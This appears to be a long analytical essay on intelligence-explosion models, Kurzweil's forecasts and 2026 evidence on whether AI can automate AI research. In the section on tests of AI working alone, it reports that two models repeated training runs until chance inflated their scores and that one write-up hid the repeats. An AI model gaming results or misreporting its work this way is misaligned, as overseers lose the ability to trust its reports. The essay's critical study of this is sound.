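Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and Good's intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Machines could think faster and faster without having a better idea than a clever person could have with enough time. Or each machine could be more intelligent than the last but take just as long to design its successor. In his example combining the two, each machine takes two years of its own time to produce one that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. Both speed and intelligence would then pass every finite level within four calendar years.

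By 2008, Yudkowsky considered faster minds less interesting than better ones. He wrote that a chimpanzee could not do in 100 years what a person does in 95, although the two share 95 percent of their genes. But faster minds are easier to model mathematically, and the equations for a speed explosion require only a trend in computing and machines that can do research.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already combined these two ingredients. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory, started from a price trend of the kind Kurzweil later charted, with the cost of computing halving every four years. He then assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, and that people could build more of them. His equations are

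dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers, and A is (ln 2)/4, which gives the usual four-year halving of costs as long as c stays at 1. Combining the two equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The c² term makes growth hyperbolic, so c reaches infinity in a finite time. When R is 1, a year's spending at the original prices buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c reaches infinity after about four and a half years. This takes about 11 years when R is 0.1 and about 21 when R is 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

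Solomonoff did not expect the number of computer scientists to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and that the assumption most likely to fail was that computing costs would keep falling. He still thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. A century of advances such as relativity, aeroplanes, lasers and nuclear weapons could then have arrived in a single year.

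Solomonoff's full schedule is slower than his equation suggests. He allowed about ten years between the first machine with human-level ability in science and a machine workforce as large as the human one, because the first machines would be expensive. Adding the 11 years that follow brings the transition to about two decades. He therefore expected a longer transition than Kurzweil did, even though only Solomonoff's model has hyperbolic growth.

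### Kurzweil's sixteen years

Kurzweil expects human-level machines in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He explains why he expects this delay in "Runaway AI", part of the section on strong AI that begins on page 259 of his 2005 book. Some readers miss the gap. Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*, for example, attributes to the book a prediction of an "almost instantaneous" blow-off once computers surpass the brain and begin to design their successors.

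He doubts that human-level intelligence is enough to start the runaway, since the world already contains about six billion examples of it. He writes that a hundred people from a shopping mall would not get far if asked to improve human intelligence, even with its design in front of them. They would probably have trouble building a simple computer, and making them think faster and remember more would not immediately help.

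A hundred scientists and engineers with the right training could improve such a design. Kurzweil expects rapid acceleration once a machine is equivalent to a hundred such people, then a thousand, then a million, all working much faster than biological humans. But he compares a machine that has just passed the Turing test to the people in the mall, because it would still have to learn the necessary skills and combine them with the necessary knowledge. He therefore expects an "era of consolidation" after 2029, with rapid gains but no explosion until the mid-2040s.

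Good's loop requires a machine skilled at design, as Good saw in 1959, and a machine might pass the Turing test without that skill.

But the comparison doesn't explain a delay of 16 years. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, $1,000 buys about 120 times the computing power of a brain by 2029, which is enough for a hundred engineers, and enough for a million would cost about $8 million. The delay would have to come from training, but people go from a general education to an engineering job in well under 16 years, and a machine has to learn the skill only once before others can copy it. Kurzweil counts this copying among the reasons a machine that matches the range of human intelligence will "necessarily soar past it".

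Someone who expects a fast takeoff can also argue that a machine might become an excellent engineer before it can pass for a person in conversation, so the loop could start before 2029. This is more plausible given Kurzweil's later view that a machine able to pass the Turing test will already far surpass the best people in most fields. That view also leaves little reason to compare such a machine to shoppers in a mall.

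Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a projection of computing capacity, not from the shopping mall argument, and the projection does not depend on who designs the chips. If a million machine engineers were at work by the mid-2030s, as "Runaway AI" allows, they would presumably improve chips faster than people had, and computing would reach his threshold before 2045. To keep the date, Kurzweil has to assume that the machines contribute just enough to continue the old trend. He also keeps it in his 2024 book, although he expects much faster progress in that book once people are no longer involved in AI development.

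Kurzweil could better defend the delay by pointing to work that faster thinking would not speed up. Chip factories take years to build, and experiments take time. These limits would explain a long gap even if machine engineers were plentiful in 2030, but he does not make this argument in "Runaway AI".

The shape of the curve also does not settle whether a takeoff is hard or soft. In the notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge describes a hard takeoff as one that might last less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. In the example where the first redesign takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long, the first eight redesigns take almost the whole 24 months, and all the rest fit into the last 68 hours. Those hours are within Vinge's limit, but they follow nearly two years of visible progress. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, notes that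 a takeoff can be continuous and still become very fast. Its example is the researcher Paul Christiano's "slow takeoff", which ends in hyperbolic growth.

### Where the curves have to stop

Physical limits apply to all of these curves. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time, so growth that depends on resources must eventually slow to that pace. A system's size and energy also limit how much information it can hold, to around 10^43 bits for a one-kilogram system about a metre across.

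These limits are too high to help much in predicting the first years of a takeoff. In the epilogue to the 2005 book, Kurzweil considers a computer that performs 10^42 calculations per second, ten thousand trillion times his estimate for all human brains together. On his fitted curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2078. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so even an explosion that stops at those limits could produce machines far more intelligent than people.

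If the first redesign in an intelligence explosion takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long, the tenth takes 17 hours and the twentieth takes one minute. Practical limits would slow the process well before that point, because nobody can manufacture and test a new chip in a minute, however quickly a machine can design one. Software can change faster, but a machine that rewrites its own program may still need long test runs to find out whether the new version is better.

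Yudkowsky's model of engineers running on their own chips can account for two kinds of delay. Engineers who think 64 times as fast will solve a problem that needs ten years of thought in about eight weeks, but thinking faster does not by itself shorten the time they spend waiting for robots to move and sensors to take measurements.

A minimum time per generation turns hyperbolic growth back into exponential growth. Suppose that machines take over chip research in 2029, when the doubling time on Kurzweil's curve is ten months. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, until it reaches a three-month minimum set by manufacturing. The 21 doublings that take 16 years on Kurzweil's curve would take about six years.

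## How well the long-run trends have held

Kurzweil's forecasts depend on trends staying regular for decades, and enough time has passed since his 1999 and 2005 books to test several of these trends. The price of computing has kept falling exponentially, though more slowly than his 2005 curve requires. The cost of running AI at a given skill level has fallen much faster than the price of computing. His chart of milestones, from the first cells to the Web, is the weakest evidence, because its straight line may reflect how people remember history.

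### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's milestones fall along a straight line because the gap after each event is roughly proportional to the event's age. People remember recent events in far more detail than distant ones, and this alone can produce such a line. Suppose someone lists one event each from 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each 90 percent of the age of the event that precedes it. The points therefore form a perfect line, although the events were chosen only to give one for each factor of ten.

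The chart's logarithmic scales also make the points look closer to a steady trend. The gap between an event and the next one cannot be longer than the time since the first event, so no point can lie above the diagonal where the two are equal. A point falls a factor of ten below the diagonal only if the next event followed within a tenth of that time. Even that much scatter looks small on a chart whose gaps range from two billion years down to 14 years.

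If important events had happened at a steady rate and people had listed them equally thoroughly for every period, the gaps between events would all be similar and the chart's line would be flat. Few people doubt that technology has changed faster in the past two centuries than in the Stone Age, but the slope of the line can't measure how much faster, because it depends on how many events people list for each period.

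Kurzweil used fifteen lists compiled by other people, which protects against his own bias but not against a bias the compilers share, and they may share one because they all looked back from roughly the same time. Combining the lists also took judgment, since the physicist Modis, who combined them, notes that the dates are generally averages of clustered events, and someone had to decide which events belonged together.

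In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium), the writer Kevin Kelly objects that a technological singularity will always seem imminent, even if the turning point has already passed. The list with one event per factor of ten has this property because its events crowd together just before the present, whenever that is. Someone who drew up such a list in 1900 would have seen history converging on 1900.

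### Modis and the S-curve

Kurzweil relied on Modis's data, but Modis rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) recalls working on the subject ten years earlier and keeping his distance from its followers because they sounded unscientific. He considers *The Singularity Is Near* one of the most serious works on the subject, but faults it for imprecise definitions, poorly checked data and missing estimates of uncertainty.

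His main argument is that every exponential curve in a real growth process turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. In the standard S-curve, the logistic, a quantity x approaches a ceiling M according to

x = M/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time when x reaches half the ceiling. Early on, this is almost the same as the exponential Me^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives 1 − x/M, so at 1 percent of the ceiling the S-curve is 1 percent below the exponential, and at 13 percent of the ceiling it is 13 percent below.

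In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) puts the "knee" of the curve at no more than about 13 percent of the ceiling, from which the quantity can grow only another 7.7 times. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis similarly allows for further growth by a factor of about ten.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if growth has reached that point. A quantity's past growth looks similar whether it is at a thousandth of a percent of its ceiling or at 13 percent, so we can't tell from the record how much growth is left. Someone who placed the knee for computing prices in 2005 would have expected a dollar to eventually buy about eight times as much computing as it did then, but by Kurzweil's count it already buys 11,200 times as much.

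Modis also argues that the American economy is no longer growing exponentially. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he revisits his milestones with twenty years of new data. He says that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. His logistic curve predicts the next one around 2033.

Comparing the forecast with later events is a fair test in principle. But if a milestone is the average date of a cluster of advances, people may not recognise one for years, and someone could already nominate smartphones or deep learning as one. Modis thinks the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, like the one around 1900. So he and Kurzweil both allow for major advances in AI around 2030, but they disagree about what happens afterwards.

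In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) responds to the general claim that growth levels off by repeating that a new S-curve begins when an old one flattens. He also restricts the law to information technologies, because storing or processing a bit takes almost no resources. Some observers had asked why razors went from two blades to four but not to eight, and he answers that razors are not an information technology. He accepts that computation has physical limits but calculates that people will not reach them until late this century.

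Restricting the law to information technologies makes it easier to defend but less general. Kurzweil writes that medical progress was linear until biology became an information technology, so even a large and well-funded field can fall outside the law. Yet he applies the law to biological evolution, on the grounds that patterns of information evolve there too. It is hard to tell in advance which fields the law covers, and a critic can reasonably suspect that a field counts as an information technology once it starts to improve exponentially.

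Some objections to endless acceleration assume a different curve from Kurzweil's. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an appendix on Michael Bess's website, argues that his reasoning soon becomes absurd. It starts from his claim that the world would repeat the twentieth century's progress in fourteen years and then again in seven. If the times kept halving, infinitely many repetitions would fit into 28 years. But Kurzweil assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which gives times of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These shrink more and more slowly, and their total has no limit.

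### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the software part of Kurzweil's forecast in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* outlines their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and people could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require scientific progress to accelerate massively.

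Allen and Greaves expected progress in understanding the brain to slow. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it. They call this the "complexity brake". Thorstad later made a similar point about research in general, but theirs concerns brain science, the field on which Kurzweil had based his software schedule.

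Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves suggested, because the genome contains it. He estimated that the compressed genome holds about 50 million bytes of design information, roughly half of it for the brain. He concluded that the trillions of connections in an adult brain must come from repeated patterns and from learning. He also argued that software improves quickly, citing a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

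The genome argument puts an upper limit on the length of the instructions for growing a brain, but not on the difficulty of working out how the finished brain thinks. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page, but reading them doesn't teach anyone to play well. The planning example shows that algorithms can improve faster than hardware. But mathematicians already had an exact definition of a solution to that problem, and nobody had one for general intelligence.

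Fifteen years later, the most capable AI systems are large language models, which companies built without a detailed account of the brain. Their success does not refute the complexity brake as a claim about neuroscience, but it makes the brake much less important for forecasting AI, because developers made rapid progress by building systems from scratch, one of the routes Allen listed.

### How Kurzweil's forecasts scored

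In 2010, Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He therefore claimed 127 successes, or 86 percent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had earlier counted 108 predictions in the same book and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct.

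Kurzweil uses "essentially correct" for predictions that he expected to come true within a few years, since the book made its forecasts by decade. Whether other predictions were correct depends on how one reads them. He counts computers "embedded in clothing and jewelry" as correct because people carry phones in their pockets and wear iPods on their sleeves. He also counts cameras and music players as computers when he says that most portable computers have no keyboard.

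Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, reports a more independent test in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online to rate each as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Nine of the eighteen people who signed up did the work. Each received the statements in a different random order, and together they made 531 assessments.

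*Assessing Kurzweil: The Gory Details* gives the instructions for assessors. They were to allow two extra years, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They had to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. They were not to give ambiguous wording the benefit of the doubt, or to mark down predictions that looked trivial in hindsight.

A separate group of volunteers on the website Youtopia also rated the statements, but they chose which ones to assess, so their result is less reliable. Armstrong later repeated the main exercise for the book's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers and 3,078 assessments.

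| Assessors and target year | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

Kurzweil's predictions were clearly less accurate over twenty years than over ten. In Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, the volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements and rated all five false. They were about virtual presence and touch, and included the predictions that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that simulated physical contact would be fully convincing.

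The 42 percent figure is hard to judge. Many of the predictions were specific, and Armstrong thinks even the Youtopia result of 30 percent is much better than chance, but nobody scored other forecasters from 1999 in the same way. The predictions also aren't independent. As one reader commented, a thousand predictions about computer speed would almost certainly come true or fail together.

The scores are also a poor test of the law of accelerating returns, because most of the predictions concern what people would do with technology. Computing could become as cheap as Kurzweil expected even if nobody wanted to wear a computer as jewellery. Another reader, looking back in 2020, thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software, which is surprising because his best data concerned hardware. Carbon nanotube chips had not arrived, but live captions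 and everyday machine translation had, mostly in the previous few years.

### The price of 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil forecast from his 2005 curve that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a leading consumer graphics card that year, had a list price of $1,599, close to $1,000 in 2005 dollars.

The result depends on how precise each calculation has to be, which Kurzweil didn't specify. At 32-bit precision, which is standard for graphics and much engineering work, Nvidia's specifications list a peak of about 83 trillion operations per second for the card, or about 1/120 of the forecast. With 8-bit whole numbers, which are often precise enough for running a neural network, the peak is about 660 trillion, or 1/15 of the forecast. The actual shortfall is larger in both cases, because programs rarely reach the peak and a working computer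 needs other parts.

Kurzweil's later figures also show slower improvement than his 2005 formula gives. For 2005 to 2023, the formula gives about a 220,000-fold improvement. In his 2024 book, he reports an 11,200-fold improvement, about a twentieth of that.

The blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) found an even larger shortfall in his 1999 forecast that a personal computer would perform 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2019. It used an iMac Pro, which cost more than $10,000 and performed 11 trillion operations per second. This was a poor choice because graphics cards offered much more computing for the money. Five Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards, a leading 2018 model, cost about $6,000 and together performed about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which was still 300 times fewer than he had forecast.

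An error of this size matters little for the 2029 prediction. If computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months, as Kurzweil now says, a 15-fold shortfall would close in about five years and a 120-fold shortfall in about nine. The hardware forecast would then come true between about 2028 and 2032.

The effect on the projection for 2045 is far greater. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled every sixteen months from the more generous 8-bit figure for 2023, it would reach about 6 × 10^19 calculations per second in 2045, less than a millionth of the 10^26 on which Kurzweil based his choice of that year. In 2010, Kurzweil still called the growth "doubly exponential" and "perfectly smooth", but his 2024 figures no longer support those descriptions.

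### AI prices and benchmark scores to 2026

Growth in computing per dollar no longer accounts for most of the improvement in what AI users can buy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this cost fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

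They estimate that the price of AI performance has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing, measured by logarithmic rates. Computing per dollar therefore doubles roughly every nineteen months, while AI performance per dollar doubles in just over three months. The difference must come from sources such as better algorithms, better training and competition between suppliers. Kurzweil's broader claim that people keep finding new ways to improve an information technology fits this record better than his hardware formula does.

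However, the benchmark data cover only three years, and only coarser evidence extends the trend back to November 2021. The price of any given level of performance also falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. A reader added that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may not reflect cheaper technology.

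Other methods give lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds an index from more than 21,000 posted prices and finds that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and the amount of text they used per task grew faster than the price of text fell. Excluding benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed Zhu's estimated rate of decline by 0.49 log points a year, compared with an overall estimate of 0.73.

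These results can all be true. Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, much as Kurzweil's chart tracks how much computing $1,000 buys. Zhu's price per task is closer to what customers pay, and they have been using newer models that do more work on each problem. The price of reaching a fixed score is the better measure for forecasting when a certain ability will become affordable.

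Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169. Extending the 14-point trend from its start gives about 167 for that date, so the model was roughly half a year ahead of the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the result notable but "just one data point".

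The faster pace after 2024 looks something like Kurzweil's succession of paradigms, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found it on only three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code. A straight line on the index is not evidence for or against exponential growth, because one index point does not represent a fixed amount of ability.

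### How close AI is to the 2029 forecast

Kurzweil has stated the forecast in several ways, and AI has already met the easiest standard, which is to pass as human in a short conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who had five minutes to chat with a person and a machine picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. The test in Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor is much harder to pass, since each judge gets two hours with each candidate.

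*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a far more demanding version, in which an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. In the same month, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reported that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick had called Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI), or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is superb at some tasks and unreliable at others.

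With three years left, the forecast looks plausible on most readings, but not yet on the reading that requires a machine to match people at everything. That is impressive, given that Kurzweil chose the date in 1999, when he was far more optimistic than most researchers.

If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil's date will have been right, but his explanation could still be wrong. For someone who gives the law of accelerating returns a 20 percent chance of being right, a correct date would raise that to 33 percent if the law made AI by 2029 twice as likely as the alternatives did. His predictions about the intermediate steps test the explanation more directly, and they have held up less well. Computing per dollar fell behind his 2005 curve, and language models were not developed through brain scanning, as he had described.

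Kurzweil's defenders can fairly reply that the law never depended on a particular method, and that language models would have been impossible without decades of cheaper computing. But without a method, the law can't be used to predict when the software will be developed.

Higher spending also made up for some of the slower progress in hardware. Kurzweil expected a computer costing $1,000 to match the brain, but developers now train and run their models in data centres that cost billions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and had reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would pass $2.5 trillion in three years, so spending can't keep growing this fast until 2045.

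## Whether AI research done by AI speeds itself up

If spending on computing has to slow down within a few years, AI can keep improving at today's pace only if progress comes from another source. The obvious candidate is Good's loop, which requires AI that can do AI research and requires each round of improvements to bring the next one sooner. By late 2026, AI was already speeding up research at one leading company, but it had failed two direct tests of whether it could run a whole research project alone. Estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of the value at which the loop would start to accelerate.

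### The condition for acceleration

Growth economists often use an equation like the one below. Here A is software efficiency, the AI capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing, and R is research effort per year.

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ

The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a year. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. With constant effort, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β.

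The returns to research depend on the ratio r = λ/β. Dividing both sides of the equation by A^(1−β) and integrating gives A^β/β = ∫R^λ dt, ignoring the starting value. If λ is 1, the integral is the total research effort so far, and A grows as that total to the power 1/β. If λ is not 1 but effort has grown exponentially, A grows as the total to the power λ/β. In both cases, efficiency doubles r times each time cumulative research effort doubles.

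Now suppose AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Apart from a constant, the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β).

Growth is faster than exponential when the exponent on A is above 1, which happens when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when r is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below.

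The dividing line is 1, as it was for k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. Software efficiency and research effort both have units, so people can estimate r from past research without measuring intelligence, which Chalmers's proportionality thesis would require.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how many times efficiency has doubled with how many times the inputs to AI research doubled over the same period. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, cites Epoch AI's estimates of 0.8 to 3.5 for several areas of AI. Those estimates cover only compute efficiency, which means getting the same result with less computing. Davidson and Houlden also allow for other kinds of software progress and count only cognitive work as the input. Their central estimate is 1.2, with a range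 of 0.4 to 3.6.

The table shows how much the value of r matters once AI does all the research, assuming that λ is 1, r stays constant and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | about 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 12 years |
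| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 15 months |

A range of 15 months to 9,000 years is too wide to settle whether Good was right. Davidson and his co-authors put the chance that software research alone would accelerate at about 50 percent, which is roughly what a central estimate so close to 1 would imply.

Better records might narrow the range, but it would still be hard to separate the contributions of people and chips, because developers added both during the years the data cover. The value of r can also change. It may fall if the easy improvements run out, as in Thorstad's fishing pond, and it must eventually fall as software nears its physical limits. An r above 1 today would therefore start an acceleration but not guarantee how far it would go.

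### Computing power for experiments

Testing ideas in AI research takes a lot of computing power. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would still have the same number of chips for them to share. Critics of the software loop think the shortage of chips would block it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

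L^0.55 · C^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or machine, and C is the computing power available for research. On a fixed number of chips, ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about 13 times as fast.

This makes it harder for the loop to accelerate. If labour grows with software efficiency but computing power stays fixed, the exponent λ shrinks to 0.55λ, and growth accelerates only if r is above about 1.8. If Epoch AI's range of 0.8 to 3.5 counts labour and computing together as the input, the range falls to about 0.4 to 1.9. The same reduction does not apply to Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2, because they already count only cognitive work.

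Defenders of the software loop reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency halves that compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments just as the number of AI researchers available to design them doubles. Labour and experiments then grow together, and the condition is again that r is above 1.

That reply works only for experiments researchers can do at a fixed level of capability. Some ideas help small models but not large ones. The largest model a company trains also tends to use as much computing as the company can afford, so better algorithms would make that model more capable without letting the company train more models of that size. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well small experiments predict results at full scale.

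The formula also assumes that enough extra thought can make up for any shortage of experiments. If each discovery needed a fixed number of test runs, the supply of chips would limit the pace of research, and adding AI researchers beyond a certain number would not speed it up. Cleverer researchers could still raise this limit by choosing better experiments, but they could not remove it.

### Software, chips and factories

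Good does not specify in his argument which part of the machine gets better. Davidson and his co-authors distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and how models use computing power when they answer. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so the same number of factories makes better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more factories, mine the raw materials and make more robots.

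The next table gives their estimates. "Effective compute" is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software that runs on it. The odds apply only if AI has fully automated the work and no regulation or conflict interferes.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Further growth in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
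| Software | About three months to train a new leading model | 50% | | 10^13-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and build up a stock of chips | 65% | 75% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% | 10^5-fold, or 10^14-fold using all the sun's energy |

The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also expected to start last. Davidson and his co-authors expect the software loop to start first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own researchers doing it. Chip designers work at other companies and pass on much of their specialised knowledge in person, so AI companies have less data for training AI to replace them. Automating chip factories also requires advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

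The high odds for chip technology come from a much larger r. Historically, each doubling of research inputs in hardware produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. At that rate, the 13 to 14 doublings that Kurzweil counts since 2005 would have needed fewer than three doublings of cumulative research. This helps explain why his price chart stayed so regular while the problems got harder. r would be lower if it counted only cognitive work, and it should fall as chips approach physical limits, but it is still far above 1.

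In chip production, if robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build. Any improvement in robot technology then pushes r above 1, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

Good's explosion could therefore still happen if r for software were below 1, but it could not start until there were better chips or more factories, and it would then move at the pace of manufacturing. It would be easier to see coming than an explosion inside a single company's software, and would look more like the long hardware trend Kurzweil had in mind.

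### Tests of AI working alone

None of these loops is complete until AI can do the research itself. Agents are already very good at research tasks that come with a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several in which agents beat human experts, including making a small language model train faster. But Good pointed out in 1959 that a machine that improves itself has to recognise an improvement. An agent can use a numerical score to do this, but much of research consists of deciding what to measure.

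In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training method. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were given a strong existing method and had to find a better one, with 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Human researchers had recently published that technique, in a paper neither model had seen.

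On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Adjusting for running time and excluding gains that fell outside the task lowers the figure to 15 percent. Even that improvement seems to have come from older methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and both models' transcripts include statements that this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up left out the repeats. A self-improvement loop that relied on such reports would keep useless changes along with useful ones, so for now people have to check each result, which takes time.

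Newer models did not match the human method, even though they had probably learned about it during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short, even when the researchers gave it the original paper. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

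Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a more open problem. They took the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, more for experiments, and full web access. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

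The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions close to the authors' own, but dismissed them after trying them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model credit unspent. AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

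These tests are small and set a high bar. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and two projects can't represent all AI research. Published techniques and strong conference submissions are also the successes among many attempts, so an ordinary researcher with six days might have failed too. Still, the agents mostly misjudged which results to believe and when to start again, and every copy in a machine workforce would repeat those mistakes.

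AI does much better as an assistant. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. People with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The speed-up over working without any AI could be larger, since the comparison group also used AI.

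### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of this acceleration.

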